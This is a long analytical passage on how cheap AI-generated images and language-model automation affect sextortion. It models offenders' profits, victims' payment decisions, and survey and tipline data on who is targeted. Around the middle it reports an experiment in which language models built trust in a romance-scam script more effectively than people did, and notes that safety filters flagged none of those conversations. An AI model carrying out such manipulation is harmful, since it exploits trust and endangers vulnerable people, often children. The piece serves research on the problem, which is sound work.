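So far the cost of labour in the model has been fixed, but language models can write messages too. In the unpromising group, 2% reply and 5% of those pay. If automation cut the cost of contact and of the image to one cent each, and the labour of pressing a threat from $5 to 50 cents, the offender would make 17 cents for each person contacted instead of losing 50 cents. This is close to Herley's case, in which a failed attack costs nothing and attacking everyone is profitable. The argument that labour costs force offenders to choose their victims therefore depends on labour staying expensive.

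Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the slow, trust-building part of a romance scam. They told participants to expect a week of chatting with two people, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other software built on two commercial language models. Both followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, and on the seventh day each asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, 46% did so when the software asked and 18% when the person asked. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the software and sent it most of their messages.

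The gap amounts to about six people. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and professional scammers might have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may not have been equally attractive. More importantly for extortion, the participants had agreed to talk to both partners, so the experiment shows that software can hold people's trust once they are talking but does not measure how many strangers would answer. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending a nude or paying a blackmailer.

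Other experiments support the narrower finding. In their 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues describe one in which participants mistook a chatbot's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In another, people shifted their answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system and by 9 after talking to a person. The reviewers add that evidence from outside the laboratory is still scarce. But Gressel and her co-workers used models well behind those available in late 2026, so their experiment may understate what software can do now.

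Extortion may be harder to automate through commercial chatbots than romance fraud. Gressel and her colleagues ran their romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them, probably because each message looked like ordinary kindness. A request for a nude from a teenager, or a threat to publish one, is much easier to recognise. An offender could use a model without such filters, but it would work less well or take more effort to use.

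### How much AI criminals have adopted

If automation were already replacing human labour on a large scale, criminals' discussions should show some sign of it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for such signs in open forums where small-time cybercriminals trade advice. They collected 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and read about 3,200 closely. They later added material up to July 2026.

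They found adoption mostly in businesses that already depended on volume and thin margins, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Forum members were interested in using deepfakes for commercial fraud, but mostly speculated about them based on news reports. Coding assistants spread quickly from January 2026, largely for ordinary software work. AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own, mainly took over routine administration and running bots.

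The closest activities to sextortion in this material are romance scams and the sale of sexual chat under a false identity. Some members used AI to talk to more people at once, while others used it to put on a more convincing performance for fewer people. Several complained that automated chat had made potential victims suspicious and that the market was saturated. Hughes and colleagues observed some of them moving towards fewer, more carefully tailored approaches that earned more from each person, so automation had made individual attention more valuable, at least for these members.

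Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, counted how often AI came up on Dread, a large English-language darknet forum. They searched for 32 AI-related terms in about 373,000 posts and comments from nine communities devoted to fraud, written between February 2018 and January 2026. They grouped the communities by the stage of fraud they covered, from building technical tools to laundering the money.

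Mentions of AI became about 20 times more frequent after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but they still made up only 0.30% of all the content. The community that discusses hacking tools produced 62% of them. Sundriyal and colleagues write in their abstract that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge, which seems too strong, since AI terms appear in about 1% of the hacking community's content and less elsewhere. There was a lot of discussion about the late stages of fraud, when fraudsters get the money out and hide it, but almost none of it was about AI. The community concerned with exploiting banks mentioned AI three times in nearly 6,500 posts and comments, and the one on laundering mentioned it five times in about 11,200. At the forum's average rate, they would have mentioned it roughly 19 and 34 times.

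People inside organised scam compounds describe much heavier use. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used a mainstream chatbot every day. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies based on the conversation so far. Workers still copied the text back and forth, and senior staff still took over to extract the money. Nobody reported a scam in which AI handled the whole trust-building stage. The insiders said this was because trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to a model.

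These accounts can be reconciled. A forum member working alone gains little from a tool that takes effort to set up, while a compound with hundreds of workers can train them all to use it. Hughes and his co-authors think that the more professional groups are probably ahead of the forums the researchers read. People who have found a profitable method also have little reason to post about it, and a search for AI terms misses anyone who uses AI without mentioning it.

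None of the three studies is about sextortion, and it is unclear whether sextortionists work more like the lone forum members or the compounds. The studies suggest that up to mid-2026 AI had made scammers' conversations cheaper and more fluent, but that people were still doing much of the work, especially at the point of payment. The labour cost that gives offenders a reason to choose their victims had fallen but not disappeared. The compounds' cost comparison is the evidence most likely to go out of date, because it depends on the price of using a model.

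### AI-made bait

AI can also help offenders lure victims with more attractive and convincing false identities. Murray's *How sextortion scammers get nude images of victims* reports a warning from eSafety, the Australian regulator, that the attractive woman offering to exchange pictures may be AI-generated. AI also hides the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give overseas offenders away. According to eSafety's *Swipe right for sextortion*, commissioner Julie Inman Grant said offenders were already skilled at face-swapping, which puts one person's face on another's body in a picture or video.

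In the cases Murray describes, the offenders used synthetic media to get a real image. They sent synthetic nudes that they claimed were their own, and the victim sent a real one back. The offender can then use that picture as leverage, and the victim cannot dismiss it as a deepfake.

In the profit model, cheaper bait lowers *c*. If *c* falls from $4 to $0.50 a person and nothing else changes, the profit from luring a group in which 20% send an image rises from $6.50 to $10 for each person contacted. An offender with a limited budget would care more about the return on each dollar of money and labour. For this group, that return rises from $1.18, slightly less than the $1.35 from sending ten-cent fakes, to $5. The same technology that makes fakes affordable can therefore give offenders a reason to concentrate on people who answer bait.

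Cheaper bait also makes more kinds of people worth approaching. For luring to be profitable, about 2% of those approached must send an image, down from about 8%, so offenders could try groups they used to leave alone. But the people they then threatened with a real image would still be a self-selected minority who had replied and sent one.

Some offenders skip this selection. In Axios' *AI's darkest turn*, Fallon McNulty of NCMEC says that offenders have used AI to make sexual images from children's profile pictures, then threatened those children, who had never spoken to them or sent them a photo. She also says that by late 2023, the exchanges in which offenders blackmail children could be over in hours, when they had once taken days or even years. A fake image therefore saves an offender less work than it once would have.

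McNulty did not say how many children were threatened without ever having replied, so it is hard to tell how common this has become. Her account still counts against the view that offenders always test a person's interest before making a threat, and it fits the profit model better. When a fake costs ten cents and a group is likely enough to reply and pay, an offender can profit from threatening everyone in it without luring anyone first. The offender still has to choose the group, and the victims McNulty described were children, whom extortionists were already targeting.

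## The view that common fakes weaken the threat, and who pays

If anyone can make a fake nude of anyone else, a person whose real picture leaks can claim it is fake too. Friends and employers can't easily check, so the picture does less damage and a threat to publish it is less effective. On this view, cheap synthetic media will eventually hurt extortionists. They can threaten more people, but if a much smaller share pays, the threats won't be worth their time, even if the fakes are free to make.

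According to this view, common fakes help two groups of victims. People whose real pictures are held by an extortionist can claim the pictures are fake, and people threatened with fakes are more likely to be believed when they tell the truth.

### From the liar's dividend to blackmail

The idea goes back to *Deep Fakes* (2019), in which the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the phrase "liar's dividend" for the way deepfakes help liars avoid accountability for things that are true. If a journalist records a politician taking a bribe, the politician can call the recording a fake, and the denial sounds more plausible to people who have seen many fakes. The same denial can help a blackmail victim escape a harm they never deserved. Some writers call this "blackmail inflation", because fakes devalue genuine compromising material much as printing money devalues a currency.

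Readers of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog made this argument in 2025, in comments on a post about bluffing emails (Schneier 2025, *The “Incriminating Video” Scam*). One predicted that the scam would die once nobody could tell deepfakes from real footage. Another said he could claim that even a genuine recording from his own webcam was fake, since anybody could make a deepfake using his face from Facebook.

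These readers were considering a threat in the abstract, and a frightened 15-year-old may react differently. A third reader in the same thread reasonably objected that of course you would claim the video was fake, "but who wouldn't?" If people give the same denial whether or not a video is real, viewers learn nothing from it and rely on whatever else they know. An offender who has talked a boy into sending a picture usually has the conversation as well. Text is easy to fake too, but a friend who recognises the boy's account and his way of writing may find the picture and conversation together convincing. Denial may therefore work worst for victims of ordinary sextortion, whose pictures are real.

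A denial also has to reach the people whose opinion matters to the victim. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 23% of victims had told a parent about the extortion, and about one in seven had told nobody. A boy who cannot bear to tell his parents about the blackmail also cannot warn them that the picture is fake.

Chesney and Citron predicted in *Deep Fakes* that blackmailers would use fakes against people who normally had "little or nothing to fear", and they did not expect the liar's dividend to rescue blackmail victims. People targeted with fakes might reasonably doubt that they could prove a fake was fake, or worry that the correction would arrive too late. Chesney and Citron had reason to think that corrections travel slowly, because a study they cite of 126,000 news stories on Twitter found that false rumours reached people ten times faster than accurate stories did. But a sextortionist usually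 threatens to send a picture to a victim's friends and family, and a victim can reach a few dozen people much more easily than the whole of Twitter.

Thorn's *Will I be believed* describes the same worry among young people. In it, a boy receives a fake sexual picture of himself. It looks so real that he expects his parents not to believe him, so he pays, and the demands get bigger. The boy is unnamed and may be an invented example. Still, his reasoning shows how a victim can know a picture is fake and pay anyway, because other people may think it is real.

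### When a victim gains by paying

A simple inequality shows what has to be true for the view to hold. A victim gains by paying if

*r*(*bB* + (1 − *b*)*N*) > *D*

*D* is the amount the offender demands. *r* is how much paying lowers the chance that the offender releases the image, so if the chance falls from 50% to 20%, *r* is 0.3. *b* is the chance that viewers believe the image. *B* is the harm to the victim if they believe it, and *N* is the harm if they don't, both in dollars. The bracketed term is the victim's expected harm from a release, and the left-hand side is the expected harm that paying prevents.

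Suppose that *r* is 0.3, *B* is $1,000 and the extortionist demands $200. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Chance that viewers believe the image | Harm if they do not | What paying is worth | Better choice at a demand of $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $300 | $279 | Pay |
| 30% | $300 | $153 | Refuse |
| 30% | $700 | $237 | Pay |
| 0% | $700 | $210 | Pay |

The first two rows show the strongest case for this view. The only difference between them is that viewers are more sceptical in the second, which makes the victim better off refusing than paying. The switch happens when *b* falls below about 52%. If viewers could not tell real pictures from fakes and judged only by how common each was, that would happen when there was roughly one fake in circulation for every real picture. In practice, viewers also know the person in the picture, which may make them more or less likely to believe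 it.

In the last two rows, an image that nobody believes still does $700 of harm. Scepticism no longer helps because once *N* is above *D*/*r*, about $667 here, the victim gains by paying whether or not viewers believe the image. The view therefore depends on the assumption, which its supporters rarely state, that a fake does little harm when people know it is fake.

It also assumes that the demand stays the same. In the second row, paying is still worth $153, so an extortionist who asks for $150 instead of $200 could get paid. More scepticism might then mean smaller payments from the same number of victims. Extortionists do adjust their prices. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) analysed bulk emails and found that the average demand was $745 in English and $249 in Spanish.

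Complying does further harm if the extortionist wants sexual images instead of money. In Thorn's survey, 18% of victims sent more sexual images of themselves and 17% performed acts on camera. A victim who does this to stop the release of a fake can no longer truthfully say that the extortionist has only fakes.

### The harm a disbelieved picture can do

Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a Thorn survey in which 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised that deepfake nudes cause psychological, emotional or reputational harm to the person depicted. The survey measured opinions about harm rather than the harm itself. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that victims describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image even when the material is entirely synthetic. They also say it is too early to tell whether AI-generated abuse images cause a distinct pattern of trauma.

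Even good evidence of distress would not be enough to determine *N*, because some of the harm comes before any release. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, argues that making deepfake pornography of a person without their consent wrongs them in itself. If she is right, the extortionist has already wronged the victim by the time the threat arrives, and no payment can undo that. Payment cannot undo the shock of seeing the picture either. *N* covers only the additional harm from other people seeing it, so a fake can hurt someone badly without giving them any reason to pay.

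Viewers can cause much of that additional harm without believing the picture. Classmates can pass round an obvious fake because it is humiliating, and strangers can use one to harass a woman they already dislike. Chesney and Citron discuss the distress of deepfake victims and cite press coverage of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. One headline quotes her as saying "I couldn't talk or sleep for three days". Another article they cite, by Ayyub herself, is about the rape threats that journalists in India face. Such threats are frightening whether or not the people sending them believe the video is real, and it is hard to know how many of Ayyub's harassers did.

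The gap between *B* and *N* may be narrowest where exposure puts the victim in danger. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness before Canada's parliament asked why a nude image of a woman is so damaging, and pointed to how people respond to women's sexuality. The witness added that image abuse often accompanies violence by a partner. A violent partner who sees a fake may take it as proof of infidelity or use it as an excuse for violence. A family that would punish a daughter for dishonouring it may care more about what the neighbours say than about whether the picture is real.

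A young gay man whose parents do not know he is gay faces a similar problem. Even if he can prove that a picture of him with another man is fake, he may still have to answer when his parents ask whether he is gay. In Thorn's survey, LGBTQ+ victims were twice as likely as others to know that the extortionist had carried out a threat (26% against 13%), and three times as likely to say they had harmed themselves afterwards. These figures cover both real and fake images, so they show only that this group has more to fear from extortion in general.

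A direct test would compare victims whose friends and relatives believed a fake with victims whose friends and relatives did not. None of the studies described so far does this. *N* is probably small for some people, such as one of Schneier's readers, who wrote that nobody who knew him would be surprised by such a video. For a teenager at school or a woman with a violent partner, *N* could be close to *B*. If so, common fakes would first protect the people who were already least vulnerable.

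### How often victims pay, and what it gets them

In Thorn's CyberTipline study, only 9% of the reports contained any detail about how the extortion had affected the victim. Of those, 38% mentioned paying.

The 38% figure is a poor estimate of how many victims pay. It may be much too high, because someone who has lost money has more reason to report, and more to describe, than someone who blocked the sender. Counting every report without such detail as a refusal would give about 3%. That is surely too low, because most of the reports come from companies, which may see the threat on their own service but not a payment made elsewhere.

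Payment often fails to end the extortion. Among the reports that mentioned paying, 27% described further demands. The true share is probably higher, since a victim who reports an hour after paying doesn't yet know whether more demands will follow. Thorn cites a Canadian Centre for Child Protection study of adults and minors in which a large majority of those who paid said the threats continued.

Further demands make paying a worse bargain. Suppose that 27% of payers face one more demand of $200, pay it too, and get nothing more in return. The expected cost of paying rises from $200 to $254. Paying is then a mistake in both cases where an image that viewers disbelieve does $700 of harm, but it is still slightly worthwhile when 90% of viewers would believe the image.

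The value of paying depends even more on *r*, which cannot be larger than the chance that the offender would release the image if the victim refused. Thorn's two studies suggest that for strangers this chance is low:

| Source | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, offender known only online | Victim knew of any threat carried out | 8% |
| Survey, offender known offline | Victim knew of any threat carried out | 33% |
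| Survey, offender known only online | Offender distributed images or personal information | 6% |
| Survey, offender known offline | Offender distributed images or personal information | 24% |
| CyberTipline reports naming a platform where the offender threatened to publish | Report confirmed distribution | 6% (102 of 1,837) |

If strangers release the image in 6% of cases, *r* is at most 0.06. It is then worth paying at most $60 to suppress a picture that would cause $1,000 of harm, even if everyone would believe it. When the victim knows the offender offline, the limit rises to $240.

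These figures may understate the risk of refusing. Victims may not find out about a release, or may report to a tipline before it happens. More importantly, some victims gave in, and that may be why the offender did not go further. But even if half of those extorted by strangers had complied, and complying had always prevented a release, the release rate among the other half would be 12%. Paying would then be worth $120, still well below the demand. A stranger will therefore probably not send the picture, which is a better reason for the victim to refuse than the hope that nobody will believe it.

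Few victims can make this calculation, and offenders try to prevent it. In 38% of the CyberTipline reports with chat logs, the offender exaggerated the consequences or threatened to ruin the victim's life. Some told children that their school would expel them or that the police would charge them as sex offenders. A teenager who believes this may put the harm at $10,000 or more, so even a 6% chance of release seems to justify paying $600. Offenders also said pictures would go viral, but when victims reported an actual leak, the pictures had mostly gone to friends and family. That can still be devastating, especially for a child, but the audience is smaller and the victim can talk to them.

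### Why nobody knows how many people pay over fakes

Some victims have paid over fakes, including Elijah Heacock and many of the teenagers in the Cybertip.ca alert that Desai reported. These cases rule out the claim that fakes are already too familiar to frighten anyone. But testing the view requires comparing how often victims pay over fakes with how often they pay over real images, and these cases don't provide that comparison.

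Thorn's two studies have too little data to answer this. In the survey, 13% of the 285 victims, or about 37 people, said someone had threatened them with a deepfake. Only 22% of all victims faced a demand for money. If that share was the same among people threatened with deepfakes, about eight of them faced such a demand, which is too few to give a meaningful payment rate.

The CyberTipline data has a similar problem. To compare payment rates, an analyst needs reports that describe both how the offender got the image and what happened to the victim. About 31% of reports describe how the offender got the image, and 11% of those involve an image that was in some way fake. About 9% of all reports describe what happened to the victim. If these features occurred independently, the 4,366 sextortion reports from the 2022 windows would contain about 13 usable cases of extortion with a fake. Those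 cases would include crude methods, such as passing off a stranger's nude as the victim's.

Victims of fakes may plausibly pay less often than people who sent a real picture, even when the fakes are believable. Someone who sent a real picture often feels guilty and wants to hide having sent it as much as the picture itself, which is a second reason to pay. However, *Will I be believed* suggests that a child may doubt that adults will believe the picture is fake, and a child who has been warned never to send nudes may expect blame either way.

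### Emails that threaten to release a video that does not exist

Extortionists were making money by threatening to release images they didn't have well before image generators became cheap. The best figures come from Paquet-Clouston and colleagues, who studied 4,340,736 extortion emails that a spam filter caught, mostly in late 2018 and early 2019. In a typical email, the sender claimed to have infected the recipient's computer through a pornographic site and filmed them with their webcam. Many emails quoted one of the recipient's passwords as proof. The team checked a sample of these passwords, and about half appeared in old data breaches that anyone could download.

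The emails asked for payment in Bitcoin, whose transactions are public. They listed 12,533 Bitcoin addresses, only 245 of which had ever received money. The team added other addresses that had been used together with these to send a single payment, since they probably had the same owners. It then removed transfers between the spammers' own addresses and any payment too large or too small to match a demand.

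That left 2,346 payments worth $1.35 million between June 2018 and April 2019, or about $576 each. A stricter filter reduced the total to $1.30 million. The researchers treat these totals as lower bounds, because other emails in the same campaigns may have used addresses the researchers never saw. They also think a single entity controlled the finances of most of the campaigns.

The response rate can't be calculated from the 4.3 million emails, because the filter blocked all of them. The payments must have come from people who received other emails, and nobody knows how many of those there were. The researchers' cost estimate allows a rough guess at the rate. It assumes that the spammers paid $10,000 a month to rent a network of hijacked computers that could send 100 million emails a month. If they used all of that capacity for 11 months, about one email in 470,000 led to a payment. Sending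 the emails would have cost $110,000, less than a tenth of the revenue.

This is a scalable attack in Herley's sense, and at about a hundredth of a cent per email it could remain profitable despite a great deal of public scepticism. The same scepticism would make it unprofitable for an offender to spend time pressing each victim.

The emails are also an imperfect precedent for deepfakes. The people who paid presumably believed, wrongly, that a real video existed, whereas a person looking at a fake nude of themselves usually knows it is fake and worries about what others will think. The emails show that people will pay an extortionist who has no leverage, but they are little evidence of whether people will pay to suppress a picture they know is fake.

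Synthetic media could bring the two situations together. Schneier advises people who receive these emails that a hacker with an incriminating video would show them a clip, so a hacker who shows nothing has nothing. That is still sound, but a clip no longer proves that the hacker has a real video, because an offender can now generate one. Someone who has supposedly been filmed in secret can't check the clip against a memory of being filmed, and may believe a convincing fake is real. The victim would then feel dishonest telling others that the video was fake.

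### Loan apps that sent altered pictures to borrowers' contacts

Predatory loan apps, a problem in India and several other countries, are a closer precedent in one respect. The apps copied the contact list from a borrower's phone. If the borrower fell behind, debt collectors threatened to send altered nude pictures of the borrower to relatives and colleagues, and sometimes did. Much of this happened before nudify tools were widely available, and the editing could be crude.

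The collectors could make up for a low *b* in the inequality in two ways. They sent the pictures to people the borrower saw every day, and even an obvious fake was humiliating in front of them, so *N* was high. They also carried out enough of their threats for borrowers to take the next one seriously, which raised the *r* borrowers expected. A stranger with a fake nude and a public list of followers can reach a similar audience but, judging by the survey figures, seldom follows through.

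The loan app cases cannot show how much the pictures increased payments. Some borrowers would have paid without any picture, because they had taken out a loan, even if the charges were abusive, and because collectors also made insulting calls to them and their families. The collectors also knew from the loan application who their target was and roughly what that person earned, whereas an extortionist who starts from a profile picture has to find this out or guess.

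## What reports and surveys show about who is targeted

If cheap synthetic media lets extortionists target anyone with a public photo, a growing share of victims should be people who never shared a sexual image. Victims should also increasingly resemble internet users in general, with more women, more older adults and more people who never talk to strangers online. If extortionists still choose victims selectively, the mix of victims can stay much the same even as fakes become common.

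A rise in victims who never shared an image could mean that offenders are targeting new kinds of people, or that they are using generated images against the same kinds of people as before. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases in which a child refused to send a nude, and the offender then generated one and used it to demand more explicit images. These children had shared no image, but the offenders had already picked them in the usual way. Only a change in victims' age, sex or habits would show that offenders are targeting new kinds of people.

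The view that common fakes weaken the threat implies that extortion should become less profitable, so that offenders eventually give up and reports level off. It does not predict who the victims will be. Tiplines are a poor test of this view because they mostly count threats, and offenders who earn less from each threat might even send more of them for a while.

### How many victims face a fake image

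Estimates of how often extortion involves a fake image vary widely. Thorn's study of CyberTipline reports gives the lowest estimate, and the Australian survey by Wolbers and colleagues gives the highest. Two figures from Thorn's US survey, *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), fall in between.

| Source | What it counts | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, CyberTipline study | The child sent nothing, and the image was fake or not really theirs | 11% | The 31% of sextortion reports that describe how the offender got the image |
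| Thorn, youth survey | Someone made a deepfake nude of the victim with AI | 13% | 285 victims |
| Thorn, youth survey | Someone claimed that another person's photo showed the victim | 23% | 285 victims |
| Wolbers and colleagues | The material was "digitally manipulated" | 41.4% | 220 victims |

The gap between 13% and 41.4% is too large to be due to chance. If both surveys were random samples, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for the lower figure and 6.5 for the higher one.

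Most of the gap probably comes from the wording, because people can manipulate a real photo without making it a fake. Analysts at the IWF regularly see collages that combine pictures of a boy's genitals and face, and sometimes his list of contacts, with text calling him a rapist or a paedophile. A boy who had sent the nude himself could truthfully say that someone had digitally manipulated it.

An offender who alters a real nude has to obtain it first, so he needs an invented image to threaten someone who never shared anything. The Australian figure is therefore probably much too high as an estimate of extortion that uses invented images.

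Thorn's survey separates AI deepfakes from the older trick of passing off someone else's nude as the victim's. The older trick needs no AI and was more common. Victims could choose more than one answer, so the share who had faced at least one of the two is between 23% and 36%. Some of these experiences date from before nudify tools were common.

The CyberTipline figure of 11% is a share of only those reports that mention how the offender got the image. Most reports don't, and as a share of all sextortion reports the figure is about 3.4%. The true share could be close to 11% if the other reports describe similar cases. But a child who never sent a picture has a good reason to say so, which would make fakes over-represented among the reports that mention a method. The 11% also includes crude fakes and other people's nudes, so the share involving AI must be lower. Almost all of these reports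 date from before mid-2023.

Thorn's 13% is the best of these estimates for AI-generated nudes. It covers all kinds of sextortion, including threats from partners and schoolmates, and its data end in October 2024.

According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 397 reports to Report Remove in 2025, or 21% of the total, included at least some imagery that the child believed was faked. The service received 420 such reports in the first six months of 2026, more than twice the previous year's rate. Children have only been able to mark their images as faked since 2025, so some of the increase may come from more of them using the option.

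These figures cover every kind of report to the service, including those from children whose classmates made a fake nude to humiliate them, and the IWF's release does not separate out extortion. Of the 1,175 reports that the service acted on in 2025, 394 involved extortion and 221 involved suspected fakes. Any number of those 221 could also have involved extortion, so fakes could have featured in anywhere from none to 56% of the extortion cases.

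### Victims who never shared an image

In a survey by Wolbers and colleagues, 11.3% of respondents had experienced sexual extortion. The rate was 25.1% among those who said they had ever shared intimate material with someone, and 6.1% among those who said they had not.

These three percentages are enough to work out roughly how many victims had never shared anything. If *s* is the proportion of respondents who had shared intimate material, then

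25.1*s* + 6.1(1 − *s*) = 11.3

which makes *s* about 27%. The other 73% had never shared anything, and 6.1% of them had experienced extortion. That is about 4.4% of the whole sample, or 39% of all victims. Roughly 86 of the 220 victims had therefore never shared an intimate image. Rounding in the published percentages changes this result by less than one percentage point, though respondents who skipped a question could change it by more.

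Many sextortion victims had never shared nudes. But respondents who had shared them were about four times as likely to have experienced extortion, so people who had never shared made up a smaller proportion of victims than the 73% they made up of all respondents.

Offenders can fake material, film people secretly, or bluff, so the 39% of victims who never shared any material is not an estimate of how many faced a fake. In the Australian survey, 6.8% of victims said the material showed them in some other private activity, such as using the toilet. The 39% who never shared and the 41.4% whose material was manipulated may be largely different people.

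The question about sharing also didn't ask when it happened. Someone who first sent a nude because an extortionist demanded it counts as having shared, and so does someone who was threatened at 14 and first sent a picture to a partner at 17. Both cases would make 39% too low as a measure of victims who had shared nothing before the threat. Some people who had sent a nude will have denied it out of embarrassment, which would make the figure too high.

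Thorn's US survey gives a rough check on how many victims had knowingly shared an image. Its chart of how soon threats followed the sharing covers 124 of the 285 victims, all of whom had knowingly shared an image, and excludes those who were unsure of the timing. So at least 44% of victims had knowingly shared an image, and at most 56% had not. Among victims who knew the offender only online, at least 32% had knowingly shared one.

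Many of the remaining victims were threatened with a real image. In the same survey, 44% of victims said someone had recorded or screenshotted the material without their consent, 13% said the offender got it from another person, and 12% said someone had hacked a device or account. Some people whose disappearing messages were saved had presumably sent the picture willingly, but did not think of this as giving it to an extortionist.

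Neither survey can show whether the proportion of victims who never shared anything is rising. Only 27.3% of the Australian victims had experienced extortion in the twelve months before the survey, so most of the results describe extortion from 2023 or earlier.

A repeat of the Australian survey might also miss a real change. If offenders started sending fakes to adolescents regardless of what they had shared, and reached an extra 2% of all adolescents, about one victim in seven would have been targeted this way. The proportion of victims who had never shared anything would rise only from 39% to 44%. With about 220 victims, each survey's estimate would have a margin of error of more than six percentage points, which is larger than the change.

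### Public accounts and contact with strangers

Wolbers and colleagues also compared people with public and private social media accounts, a more direct test of whether a public photo puts someone at risk. Of respondents who usually kept their accounts public, 15.2% had experienced extortion, compared with 10.4% of those who usually kept them private.

The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than the one for sharing. The same arithmetic as before suggests that about a fifth of respondents and about a quarter of victims had public accounts. The other three-quarters of victims usually kept their accounts private.

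If both differences were entirely causal, the proportion who had experienced extortion would have been 6.1% instead of 11.3% if nobody had shared an intimate image, and 10.4% if everybody had kept their accounts private. The real effects could be quite different. Some victims may have made their accounts private after the extortion, which would hide part of the risk of a public account. A private account may also still show strangers a profile picture. On the other hand, people with public accounts may talk to more strangers.

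Contact with strangers was itself associated with extortion. Among respondents who had an online friend they had never met, 13.8% had experienced it, against 6.5% of those without one. For people who had made an online dating profile the figures were 19.7% and 8.8%. The number of social media platforms someone used made an even bigger difference:

| Platforms in use | Had experienced sexual extortion |
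|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 or 3 | 8.1% |
| 4 or 5 | 13.5% |
| 6 to 10 | 20.7% |
| More than 10 | 29.6% |

A person on ten platforms probably has more public photos than a person on one, but also has more inboxes that strangers can write to, and the survey data cannot be used to separate these two factors. Respondents with an English-speaking background were also more likely to have experienced extortion than others (11.8% compared with 6.8%), perhaps because offenders found them easier to talk to.

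About two-thirds of the Australian victims had met the offender only online, and 90.9% of that group said the offender had contacted them first. For 45.9% of all victims, the first threat came less than a day after the first contact. This speed is consistent with an offender who already had a fake when making contact, but also with the familiar pattern in which the offender and victim quickly exchange nudes.

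Victims in this survey were still more likely than other young people online to have shared images, befriended strangers and used many platforms. This supports the view that extortionists select their victims, or at least that some people's habits bring them into contact with extortionists more often. The survey covers the period when nudify tools were just becoming cheap, so it cannot rule out a later change in who is targeted.

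### Whether the victims' age and sex have changed

Boys aged 14 to 17 accounted for 98% of the extortion reports the IWF acted on in 2025. They cannot make up the same share of all victims, because tiplines mostly record financial sextortion. But changes in one tipline's figures over time can still be informative if its bias stays roughly constant.

From 2023 to 2025, the IWF assessed 748 reports of sexual extortion, 92% of which involved boys. Boys made up 98% of the 2025 reports, so they must have made up only about 85% of those in 2023 and 2024. The profile of victims therefore narrowed just as fakes were becoming cheap, when it should have broadened if everyone were now a target.

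A small shift back towards girls followed. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, from October 2026, put boys at 95% of extortion reports to Report Remove in the first half of the year, so girls' share had risen from about 2% to about 5%. Their reports rose from about eight in the whole of 2025 to about 20 or more in six months. Fakes could be the reason, since most nudify tools specialise in women's bodies, but so could publicity that reached more girls, and there are too few reports to tell.

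AI-generated abuse images mostly show girls, whereas most people who report extortion are male. The IWF identified 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, and girls appeared in 98% of those where analysts recorded age and sex, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The IWF reported that some of the children were under two, so nobody could have been threatening them directly. If everyone shown in a fake were equally likely to face extortion, most reports to tiplines should come from girls. However, an extortionist may send a fake only to the victim, in which case the IWF would not find it. Girls threatened this way could be missing from both sets of figures.

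Older records show that extortion of adults was already widespread before good image generators were cheap. The FBI's internet crime centre received more than 16,000 extortion complaints in the first seven months of 2021, with losses of over $8 million (Bîzgă, 2021, *Internet Users Lost $8 Million in Extortion Scams in 2021, FBI Warns*). Nearly half of the victims were aged 20 to 39. People over 60 were the third-largest age group, and people under 20 made the fewest complaints. Most victims said they had met the fraudster on a dating site or app.

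A 65-year-old victim in 2026 is therefore not evidence that fakes have exposed a new age group to extortion. The same caution applies to a victim's sex. In Henry's ten-country survey, conducted before the most recent image generators came out, 15.7% of men and 13.2% of women said someone had threatened to share their intimate images. Younger adults were more likely to report a threat, and LGBTQ+ respondents were about twice as likely as others. Repeating the survey would show whether these differences have shrunk, as they should if a public photo is now enough to make someone a target.

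### What the rising report totals measure

Financial sextortion reports to NCMEC rose from 26,718 in 2023 to more than 36,000 in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025 (NCMEC, 2026). Reports grew by more than a third each year. Growth did not clearly speed up in 2025, although a fake nude already cost well under a dollar by mid-2024.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows a much larger increase in reports of online enticement to the same tipline, which rose 158% from 2024 to 1.4 million. Enticement means communicating with a child online in order to commit a sexual offence or abduction. It includes sextortion, which accounted for only a little over 80,000 of the reports, or less than 6%.

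Some of the growth in enticement reports is due to the REPORT Act of 2024, a US law that requires companies to report enticement as they must report child abuse images. Because financial sextortion falls within enticement, the Act may have raised that count too. The 37% rise in financial sextortion reports from 2024 to 2025 is less likely than the 158% rise in enticement reports to be mainly due to the Act, but some of it could be. NCMEC warns that offenders are moving conversations more quickly to encrypted apps, some of which report little or nothing. That would hide part of any real increase.

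NCMEC's figures on AI are even less useful for measuring extortion with fakes. The CyberTipline received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after finding suspected abuse images in training data, and those reports included no information that would help police find an offender or a victim. NCMEC sorts most of the rest by how people used AI, for instance to generate an image or alter an existing one, and has no separate category for extortion. More than 133,000 reports contained too little information to tell how people had used AI.

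Companies also rarely label AI-generated images and videos as such, so a count based on their labels would miss most of them. The reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023. Companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000.

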